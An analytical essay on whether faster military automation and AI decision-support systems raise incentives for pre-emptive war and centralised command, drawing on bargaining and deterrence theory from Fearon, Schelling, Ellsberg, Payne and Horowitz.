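# Faster Military Automation and the Incentives for Pre-emptive War and Central Control

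## The claim about speed, and the terms it uses

Military automation is the use of machines and software for work that soldiers and officials once did themselves, from watching radar screens to drafting plans of attack. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites early examples from the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which engaged incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator had switched that mode on. Decision-support systems are newer. They sort information, propose targets or draft options for a human who decides. They shorten the time from detecting something to deciding what to do and striking, and some strategists think this changes how wars begin and who runs them.

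The argument has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first-strike claim is that faster automation increases the advantage of attacking first, which gives a government in a crisis more reason to start a war it might otherwise have avoided. The central-control claim is that speed gives political leaders and top headquarters more reason to make decisions themselves, because taking advice and working through commanders takes time they no longer have.

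The first-strike claim dates back at least to the late 1950s, when American strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter studied surprise attack with nuclear bombers and missiles and asked when the fear of being struck first could lead a government to strike first. Writers on military AI returned to the question from about 2015. Kenneth Payne of King's College London argued that AI favours the attacker, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer wrote in 2017 about autonomous weapons escalating a clash faster than people could intervene, and Michael Horowitz published "When Speed Kills" in 2019. The central-control claim comes from separate work by historians of command, who asked whether leaders used the telegraph, the radio and the satellite link to run battles from a distance.

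### Pre-emption, prevention and the levels of command

A pre-emptive war is one that a government starts because it believes the other side is about to attack and that it is better to strike first. A preventive war is one that a government starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, without believing that an attack is imminent. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though some historians dispute that description. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 had a preventive motive, though it was a single raid and not a war.

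The first-strike claim is about pre-emption. Choosing targets minutes faster matters to a government that expects a missile attack tonight, but very little to one worried about its rival's strength in ten years. Automation could also give a government a motive for preventive war if it feared that a rival would soon field much faster forces. But that motive is a fear about the future balance of power, so a war that resulted from it would not be evidence that short decision times cause wars.

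First-strike advantage is how much better a side expects to do if it attacks first than if its enemy does. Leaders act on this expectation, which may be wrong. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side, even in a crisis, gains by attacking first out of fear of being attacked. The decision window is the time between the first usable warning and the moment when a response would come too late. Automation shortens this window when it speeds up an enemy's strike, but it also lets a government do more within the window by speeding up its own analysis. A very short window is the reason for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands.

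Command has three levels. At the political level, heads of government and their ministers decide whether to use force and for what purpose. At the operational level, a commander runs a campaign or a theatre (a region of war). At the tactical level, units fight. Central control means that political leaders or the top headquarters make decisions that field commanders would otherwise make. Under mission command, superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Pre-delegation means that a superior gives a subordinate or a machine advance authority to use force under stated conditions.

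A staff is the group of officers and officials who gather information, prepare options, check plans and advise a commander or leader, but who have no command authority themselves. Before the commander approves a plan, the staff finds out whether the necessary fuel, aircraft and intelligence are available. Staff work accounts for much of the delay in a military decision and much of the checking.

### What each claim needs

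For the first-strike claim to hold, five things have to be true together:

1. Automation shortens the whole cycle from detection to strike. An hour saved in one step changes little if the aircraft still wait days for their orders.
2. The time saved helps the side that attacks first more than it helps the defender, who can also detect and intercept faster.
3. The advantage survives the reply. A second-strike force, meaning weapons (usually nuclear) that would survive an attack and could still retaliate, can make even a very successful opening blow a bad bargain.
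4. Each government suspects that its rival is making the same calculation, and has too short a decision window to find out.
5. Leaders act on the incentive when the moment comes.

The central-control claim needs its own chain:

1. The decision window becomes shorter than ordinary consultation.
2. Leaders respond by deciding themselves, when they could pre-delegate instead.
3. They have a good enough picture of events, and good enough communications, to do it.
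4. Staffs and operational commanders drop out of the process. If a staff uses the same software and finishes in minutes, nobody has a reason to skip it.
5. The advice that leaders skip would have improved the decision.

How leaders respond to a short window looks like the most doubtful link in the central-control chain. Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline* that decision support may instead push decisions down to operators who act on software prompts, or scatter them among headquarters whose systems make different recommendations.

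Central control also doesn't depend on machine speed. Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, compares two American operations against Iran. In Midnight Hammer, on the night of 21 June 2025, B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on nuclear sites in about 25 minutes. Planners had matched the weapons to the targets over the preceding years, and the crews followed a script. Epic Fury, the campaign that President Trump ordered on 28 February 2026, relied on AI-assisted targeting and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. So the more centrally scripted operation was the one planned slowly. The comparison at least separates how fast a force acts from how high up decisions are made, but a single pair of cases is weak evidence, and Oktenli concedes that a few long-watched bunkers suit a script far better than a country-wide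 campaign does.

### One decision, step by step

A military strike has six steps: detecting a target, identifying it, weighing the options, authorising the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. By late 2026, software had greatly shortened some of these steps but barely changed others. Most of the published figures are American.

Detection and identification have changed most. The main US system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir integrates for the Pentagon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Maven combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They report that the system had 20,000 active users in 2025. By September 2026, more than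 100,000 personnel were using it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

The 20-for-2,000 figure measures staffing. The most cited statement about time comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command and so the operational commander of Epic Fury. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said in a video on 11 March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days "into seconds". He named no system and gave no measurements, and he was praising his own campaign, so the remark is best taken as a rough order of magnitude. According to Jewish World Review's copy of a Bloomberg report, his spokesman said that software does the initial screening of incoming data, which frees analysts for higher-level analysis and verification.

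Finding a target faster does not mean it has been checked. On Epic Fury's first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings from the US military's investigation, as relayed in Oktenli's RUSI commentary, indicate that the strike relied on data roughly nine years old, from when the building was part of a military compound. Oktenli blames the compressed targeting cycle, which he thinks removed the time when somebody would have checked the date. This is an inference, and a slower process might have missed the error too. He himself cites the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened long before such software existed.

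The best figures on how quickly machines weigh options come from trials. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human teams draw up courses of action for the same kind of problem. The Department of War reported that in the second experiment, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though officials said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90. Breaking Defense (2026) reported the next round in January. According to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, software in that round drew up plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable.

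Those results compare the best machine with typical human performance, in a test that the Air Force ran and whose results it called initial. The plans covered fuel, timing, routing and the mix of forces, which is far less than a campaign plan involves and further still from a decision about whether to fight. Developers are pushing the same capability towards real operations. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described one such product in June, for which that speed is only an aim.

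Humans still formally authorise strikes, and Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. But those decisions now arrive faster. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on each target, since many review targets in parallel and may have approved a good number before the war began. Still, the pace shows why people outside the command doubt that approval amounts to control. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target, and warns of over-reliance on the system. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough.

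All of these approvals came during a war the president had already ordered. None of the figures measures how long a head of government takes to decide to start a war, which is the decision the first-strike claim is about.

The strike itself has sped up less than the other steps, at least when aircraft carry it out. US doctrine still allows 72 hours for the joint air tasking cycle, the process that turns a commander's guidance into a day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break the cycle down as follows.

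| Stage | Hours before missions begin | Product | Scope for decision-support software, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive | Outside their study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list | High |
| Choice of weapons and allocation of aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan | High for allocation; choosing weapons still needs experienced people |
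| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order | High |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Missions flown | Outside their study; existing tools already support it |
| Assessment | During and after | Damage assessment | Outside their study; Maven already supports it |

The timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and an Air Force manual reaffirmed it in 2024. One of the two authors saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003, who wanted to move a few dozen known targets up the list and had to wait three or four days. There is a faster process for unexpected targets, but it depends on a small number of aircraft that commanders hold on alert. The obstacle is largely clerical, because much of the necessary data sits in spreadsheets and slides at individual units, in conflicting versions. The authors found no software that manages the whole cycle, and they think such software could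 greatly shorten it.

Ground-based fires are quicker because Maven already serves the Army's artillery and missile units. Assessment has also sped up somewhat, and the authors expect language models to further shorten the processing of damage and mission reports. Software can now list targets far faster than an air force can plan attacks on them. A 72-hour cycle is also a bigger constraint on a government that has to react than on one that picks the date and plans beforehand.

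### What governments say about speed

The official American view is that speed is decisive. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins" he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system does what people intend. He mainly demands faster adoption. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

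Some of the speed Hegseth calls for in the memo is speed in war. He told the department's digital and AI office to set "operational cycle-time" metrics for seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to destroying it). The memo contains nothing about striking first in a crisis or moving decisions to the top. In it, Hegseth calls for the latest models at every echelon and AI tools for three million personnel, which if anything gives lower ranks more of the means to make decisions.

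On 16 September 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used language closer to that of the first-strike claim. MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War* quotes him as predicting that advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first. But he was talking about advantage within a fight, and a force can value acting first in every engagement without wanting to start the war.

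Chinese officials emphasise technological independence and restraint instead, at least in the statements that a Harvard study group collected in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Xi Jinping calls for self-reliance and "mastery across all core AI technologies". In 2020 China affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of its programme to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Its 2022 position paper on military AI, which it presented at the United Nations, stresses safety and control in use. China does not claim in any of these statements, as the study group reports them, that the faster decision wins. Governments write UN position papers for foreign readers, so the lack of such a claim is weak evidence about what Chinese planners believe.

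American analysts still treat the Chinese programme as a reason to hurry. Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the US National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that rivals' work on "intelligentized warfare" presses American forces to adopt AI faster, and that this pressure can make their institutions less tolerant of evaluation and debate.

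## How an advantage in striking first can lead to war

Political scientists and economists have offered two main explanations of how an advantage in striking first might lead two governments to fight when both would rather stay at peace. In one, the advantage leaves no agreement that both sides could trust each other to keep. In the other, each side attacks because it fears that its rival is about to.

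### Why there is usually a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments fight when war is costly and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. To account for a war, one has to show that a government expected to gain from it and explain why that government couldn't get something better by bargaining.

His simplest example has two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them ($50 on average, minus the $20), so neither should accept less than $30. Any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

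The general version works the same way. Two states, A and B, dispute something such as territory, and A's share of it is x, a number between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. War costs A c_A and costs B c_B, both measured as fractions of the prize's value. A therefore expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace whenever x lies between p − c_A and p + c_B, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. This range always exists because both costs are positive.

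Fearon assumes that the issue in dispute can be divided, that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their state's survival, and that both sides recognise a single true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. He considers these assumptions reasonable, and under them a war between rational governments needs some further explanation. He finds two explanations convincing. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. The second is that they can't trust each other to keep a deal that both would like. He treats the first-strike advantage as a case of the second.

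### What a first-strike advantage does to the deal

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce peace, neither can rely on it. The prospect of future dealings often keeps people honest, but it doesn't help here because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

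In the bargaining model, let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B attacks first. A will keep to a peaceful division only if its share is more than p_f − c_A, and B will keep to it only if A's share is less than p_s + c_B. Both conditions can hold only if p_f − p_s is smaller than c_A + c_B. In other words, attacking first rather than second must raise A's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined costs of war.

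Suppose that war costs each side 0.15 and that A's chance of winning is 0.5 whoever attacks first. Both sides will then accept any division that gives A between 0.35 and 0.65. If A's chance is 0.6 when it attacks first and 0.4 when B does, that range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, each side needs a share of at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking. The shares add up to only 1, so no division can satisfy both sides.

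Even then, both sides would prefer some divisions to war. An even split gives each side 0.5, whereas a war in which both attacked at once, with even chances, would give each only 0.35. But either could get 0.55 by breaking the agreement and attacking first, and both know this. Because of this first-strike advantage, no deal holds without an outside enforcer.

A first-strike advantage can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war only if attacking first improves a side's odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but never closes. If a new technology makes total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate less likely, the range can widen, because leaders who care most about survival will fear war more. Anyone who argues that automation favours the attacker has to specify which of these effects they mean.

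Powell (2006) groups first-strike advantages with other problems, including bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. All of these problems involve the prospect of a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power. This suggests that even a very fast attack wouldn't produce the problem if it barely changed the military balance.

Fearon doubts that many wars fit the extreme case in which no deal can hold. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he doesn't find even them reasoning that no deal could hold, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war.

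The same figures show how that could happen. Suppose each side overestimates its own chance of winning by 0.1. With no first-strike advantage, A would hold out for at least 0.45 and B would let A have up to 0.55, so they could still settle. If the true chances are 0.6 for the side that strikes first and 0.4 for the other, the same mistakes lead A to demand at least 0.55 and B to concede no more than 0.45, so no settlement is acceptable to both. A first-strike advantage also makes bluffing riskier. If A holds out for 0.6, B does better to give in when there is no first-strike advantage, but does better to attack when the chances are 0.6 and 0.4.

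These mistakes are also hard to correct. A government could persuade an overconfident rival by explaining how it plans to win, but that might spoil the surprise the plan relies on. In Fearon's example, Japanese leaders before the 1904 war with Russia knew their army's quality much better than the Russians did but couldn't safely share what they knew.

A narrow range makes war more likely but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

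### Fear of the other side's fear

In Fearon's extreme case, a government would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful, more out of opportunism than fear. A pre-emptive war, by contrast, requires the belief that the other side is about to strike. Thomas Schelling developed the best-known theory of how two governments could come to believe this about each other.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small fears could build on each other until two rational opponents attacked. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first edition 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and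 so on.

How much fear is enough to justify an attack? Measure everything as a loss compared with peace:

- a is the loss from striking a side that would have waited.
- b is the loss from being struck while waiting.
- c is the loss if both strike.

If q is the chance that the other side strikes, the expected loss is q × b from waiting and q × c + (1 − q) × a from striking. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss when q is greater than a/(a + b − c). Schelling gives an equivalent rule in a footnote, where a side attacks if the odds q/(1 − q) exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting, which is a/(b − c) in this notation.

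The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. With a = 20, b = 100 and c = 80, the threshold is 20/40, or 0.5, so a government should hold back unless it thinks the rival is more likely than not to attack. If b rises to 160, the threshold falls to 0.2, because waiting would now do more harm if the rival attacked, even though the rival is no more hostile. If b were no larger than c, striking first would not reduce the government's losses, so no amount of fear would justify it.

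To explain where the chance q comes from, Schelling gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both players knew both figures. In his main example the threshold is 0.5. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking wrongly, both can see that neither has enough reason to strike, so fear of the other's fear doesn't raise the risk. If one side's chance is 0.8, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the dangerous side, foreseeing this, attacks too. The background risk therefore either stays as it was or tips both sides into certain war, whereas Schelling had expected small risks to multiply into larger ones.

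Two calm governments that each know the other is unlikely to attack shouldn't frighten each other into a war. Fearon reports that Robert Powell went further in 1989, arguing that there is no dynamic of reciprocal fear between rational adversaries. Fearon also finds it far-fetched that two states that each want to attack only if the other does would fail to resolve the matter by talking.

Schelling did find a spiral once he relaxed the assumption of a single calm decision-maker. If the householder and the burglar may shoot out of nervousness, and each gets more nervous as the other does, their fear feeds on itself. Something similar can happen when a government decides by vote. Members have different thresholds for attacking, so the number in favour grows with the danger, and the result can depend on who is absent that day.

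His version about warning systems is the most useful for thinking about speed. A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or an attacking aircraft for a seagull, and with a given system, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly require less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to require less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the risk either settles at a higher level or keeps rising, even if both governments are rational.

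Having less time to decide plausibly makes this worse, because a government that has less time to check must accept a higher risk of one error or the other. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects AI tools to shorten the time available, but he concedes that his arguments, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive.

### When slight uncertainty is enough

Fearon's confidence that talking can help avoid war depends on both sides seeing the situation the same way. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; revised version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010), Chassang and Padro i Miquel examine what happens when the two sides' views differ very slightly.

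In their model, two armed groups decide in every period whether to stay peaceful or attack, and peace continues until one of them attacks. A group can have two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the pre-emptive motive is the loss it would avoid by attacking an opponent that is attacking anyway. If both groups know exactly how much peace is worth, peace can last provided that permanent peace is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. The harm from suffering such an attack doesn't affect this condition, because neither group expects one while peace holds.

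Now suppose that each group has its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of what peace is worth. Neither can be quite sure how the other has read the situation, and a group that is close to attacking has to wonder whether its opponent is closer. In this setting, called strategic risk, fear matters even when the errors become vanishingly small. Two equally armed groups can remain at peace only if a is greater than b − c in the letters used above, where a now measures the loss compared with permanent peace. This is the same as requiring Schelling's threshold to be above 0.5, which means that each side has to be willing to wait even if it puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent.

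| Invented case | a | b | c | Chance of attack above which striking pays | Can peace last under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | Borderline |
| Being caught waiting is much worse | 20 | 160 | 80 | 0.2 | No |
| Both sides can retaliate after any attack | 90 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | Yes |

This test is much harder to pass than Fearon's. If A and B agree on an even split in his model, with costs of 0.15 and chances of 0.6 and 0.4, peace is worth 0.5 to each, attacking first 0.45, attacking at the same time 0.35, and being attacked first 0.25. The losses compared with peace are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which gives a threshold of one third. The deal meets Fearon's condition, because neither side would attack a rival it was sure would not attack, but it fails the test for strategic risk. For it to pass, A's chances would have to be closer together than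 0.575 and 0.425, half the gap that Fearon's condition allows.

That calculation joins two models built for different purposes, so the exact fraction shouldn't carry much weight. Chassang and Padro i Miquel leave out bargaining and communication between the groups, so they haven't shown that Fearon is wrong about the value of communication. They have shown that peace isn't necessarily safe just because both sides know it is better than war. Hotlines and inspections may therefore matter more than a theory of well-informed governments would suggest.

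The paper's results about weapons also depend on which motive is stronger. When information is perfect, more weapons on both sides always help to keep the peace, because they make attacking less rewarding. Under strategic risk, more weapons can make war more likely if they mainly increase the harm to a side that is attacked while it waits. Extremely destructive weapons deter war, because with enough of them it hardly matters who strikes first. Weapons of intermediate destructiveness may be destabilising, and the paper's example is semi-automatic guns in civil wars.

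Unequal strength can also reduce the incentive to pre-empt, because a much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker one can do little to protect itself by launching one. But the weaker group has to keep enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive.

In these models, fear can make a government either more aggressive or more cautious. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), an aggressive rival makes a government more inclined to fight only if conflict would do little damage and striking first would bring a large advantage. Otherwise, the government becomes more inclined to back down. A spiral of fear therefore looks more likely in a limited conventional clash than in a conflict between two countries that could both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

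### Forces that can survive an attack

Even when both sides are strong, a crisis can be unstable if striking first gives an advantage. Schelling distinguishes a situation in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. Two men with revolvers in the Old West were in the first situation, which is more dangerous, because either could kill the other and drawing first might save his own life. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have much reason to draw first.

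A second-strike force does the same for governments. It raises a, because even a peaceful rival will retaliate if attacked. It also brings c closer to b, because striking at the last moment no longer prevents much of the damage. In the last row of the table, these changes raise the threshold to about 0.95. Schelling adds that a government with secure forces has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm, so a short decision window is also less dangerous.

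Schelling regards a weapon that can kill people but can't damage the other side's missiles or bombers as profoundly defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. Weapons aimed at military targets create that temptation. Counting weapons is also misleading, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an enemy first strike.

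Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk" and used it to judge military purchases. He assumed that a government that decides to strike always manages to strike first, so c equals a and the threshold is a/b. His example was a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation and do little to make an attack less attractive.

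However, they would add a great deal to an American first strike. This would make being struck first much worse for Soviet leaders, which would lower their critical risk. It would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack. Ellsberg thought submarine-launched missiles had the opposite effect, because they could survive a surprise attack without greatly improving an American first strike.

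Ellsberg's formula also shows the limits of retaliation as a deterrent. A government that is certain an attack would be disastrous may still attack if it is sure enough that it will otherwise be hit first. A second-strike force raises the level of certainty needed to make attacking the better choice, but it rules out that choice entirely only if striking first has become as bad as being struck.

The European missiles are an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If attack has the advantage and the forces look alike, a government that wants only to protect itself will buy weapons that frighten its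 neighbours, and it can't easily prove that its intentions are peaceful. Cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, which in the terms used above means a small b and a large a.

Fearon accepts that the security dilemma can drive arms races, but he doesn't think it explains war by itself, because frightened states still have reasons to bargain. His objection seems right on this point. Jervis explains how governments that don't want a war come to own forces that reward striking first, but explaining why they attack also requires Fearon's problem of trust or Schelling's problem of fear.

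Schelling's remedy was for governments to make themselves visibly less able to surprise each other. He compares them to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since only then can they do business. A government could likewise gain by helping to pay for its rival's warning system, although Schelling notes that some improvements in warning could increase false alarms. Agreements about alert procedures are harder to enforce, because inspectors can see whether a country has a radar network but not how long its leaders will wait for confirmation before responding to a warning.

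## Whether automation makes striking first more rewarding

How much a side gains by attacking first depends on how many of the enemy's weapons it can find, how many it hits before they move, how many of the attacking weapons the enemy intercepts, and what the enemy has left to retaliate with. Automation can change all of these, and both sides can acquire it.

### An attack that arrives in 30 minutes

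Suppose a country keeps 100 mobile missile launchers at its bases, and an attack would arrive 30 minutes after the first warning. If the crews need 45 minutes to disperse, most of the launchers are still within reach when the weapons land, and the attack destroys 60 of them. If automation cuts dispersal to 20 minutes, perhaps by confirming the warning sooner and sending every crew a route at once, the same attack destroys only 15, a quarter as many.

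The share of launchers lost is the share that the attacker locates, multiplied by the share of those still within reach when the weapons arrive, multiplied by the share of weapons that get past the defences. The table assumes that the attacker sends one weapon at each launcher it locates, and that a weapon destroys any launcher it reaches.

| Invented case | Located | Of those, still within reach | Weapons that get through | Launchers lost, of 100 |
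|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender disperses in 45 minutes | 75% | 80% | 100% | 60 |
| Defender disperses in 20 minutes | 75% | 20% | 100% | 15 |
| Defender disperses in 20 minutes, but attacker tracks launchers on the move | 90% | 70% | 100% | 63 |
| Defender disperses in 45 minutes, with automated interceptors | 75% | 80% | 50% | 30 |

The same technology can therefore raise or lower the advantage of striking first, depending on who uses it and for which task. Better search software helps the attacker more, since the defender already knows where its own launchers are. Faster planning and orders probably help the defender more, because the attacker can plan beforehand, as with the air tasking cycle.

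Quick dispersal also helps before any attack begins. Launchers leaving their bases can look like preparation for a strike, so a government that needs 45 minutes to disperse them has to either move them early, on weak evidence, or rely on launch on warning. A government that needs only 20 minutes can keep them at their bases longer.

How much the surviving launchers help the defender depends on whether they carry conventional or nuclear missiles. With conventional missiles, keeping 40 launchers instead of 85 could greatly worsen the defender's chances, perhaps by more than Fearon's condition for a stable settlement allows. With nuclear missiles, 40 launchers could still destroy dozens of cities, so even the slow defender would deter most attackers. Automation could therefore change the outcome more in a conventional war, or in an attack on a nuclear force so small or exposed that none of it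 might survive.

### Payne's case that AI favours the attacker

In the *Survival* article *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) thinks that nuclear weapons heavily favour defence, provided they can survive a first strike, but that AI should favour the offence because it is fast, precise and free from human biases in analysing information. He accepts that defenders can use these qualities too, but gives two reasons why attackers would gain more.

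Payne gives two reasons why AI could favour the attacker. First, the attacker has the initiative by definition, and Payne thinks that with mature AI this alone might be enough to overwhelm the defence. Second, people value what they already hold above what they might acquire, and they gamble more when they are losing than when they are winning. Payne traces part of the traditional strength of defence, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described, to this attachment to what one holds. Machines lack this attachment, so a defender that relies on them loses one source of its determination to hold out.

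Payne also expects small differences in quality to matter a great deal, because a slightly faster or more accurate system could win consistently. What matters most is therefore whether a side has the best algorithm. By contrast, even a crude nuclear arsenal such as North Korea's can deter a much more sophisticated enemy.

Initiative is the part of this most relevant to striking first, but the value of a head start depends on how long the other side takes to react. In the invented case, a head start was worth 60 launchers against a slow defender and 15 against a quick one. So Payne's conclusion holds only if attackers speed up more than defenders do. That could happen if, for instance, a government let software plan attacks but still required a minister to approve every reply.

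The psychological argument depends on machines deciding for themselves how hard to fight and what risks to run. Today's decision-support systems mostly make proposals to officers, who are as attached to their own territory as ever. Even if machines did take over those choices, they might make conquest easier in general without adding much to the advantage of striking first. As Fearon showed, making attack easier narrows the range of possible settlements but doesn't eliminate it.

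The argument about quality may not support the first-strike claim. If the better algorithm wins regardless of who starts the war, neither side improves its odds by starting. The danger comes from Payne's further point that nobody can be sure before a war whose AI is better, which he thinks could encourage brinkmanship and miscalculation. Suppose the better system is certain to win, fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 15 per cent of what they are disputing, and each government is 70 per cent confident that its own system is better. Each will demand at least 55 per cent, so no division can satisfy both, even though neither gains by striking first.

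Governments would find it hard to correct such a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes and missiles, and that existing methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its systems.

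AI could also change the number of wars in ways that have little to do with who strikes first. Payne suggests that countries unwilling to accept casualties might start wars they would once have avoided, because machines would take more of the risk. These countries might also be more willing to resist aggressors who had counted on their reluctance to fight. He considers the net effect unclear.

### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

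Nuclear-armed states hide weapons on mobile launchers and submarines so that some will survive a first strike and can be used to retaliate. Payne thinks AI improves an attacker's chances against a small nuclear arsenal and could even shift the balance against a larger one. If he is right, automation makes these hidden weapons less likely to survive.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*), Horowitz (2026) describes how this might happen. On land, drones could constantly watch mobile launchers while algorithms combined data from many sensors quickly enough to track the launchers in nearly real time. Faster, more accurate conventional weapons could then hit them. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report submarines passing through. Software could also suggest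 where to search and improve tracking. Payne imagines shoals of underwater robots in such passages detecting submarines from tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field.

Horowitz then gives reasons to doubt it. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, send its position to a weapon, and get the weapon there before the launcher drives off. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures, but the area to search shrinks faster than the delay does. This is the strongest reason to think that automating the chain from sensor to weapon could matter.

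But an attacker who wants to avoid nuclear retaliation has to do this for every launcher at almost the same moment, possibly across a very large country, while the enemy tries to hide them. Horowitz thinks that assuming an attacker could track and strike them all at once "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies". So many things could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. He makes an exception for an attack without warning, when the defender might not be hiding its launchers.

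*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) had argued that even a low probability of one weapon surviving and striking back could be enough to deter a first strike. The table shows how hard it is for an attacker to rule out retaliation. It gives the chance that the attacker destroys every launcher, assuming that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 launchers | All of 100 launchers |
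|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

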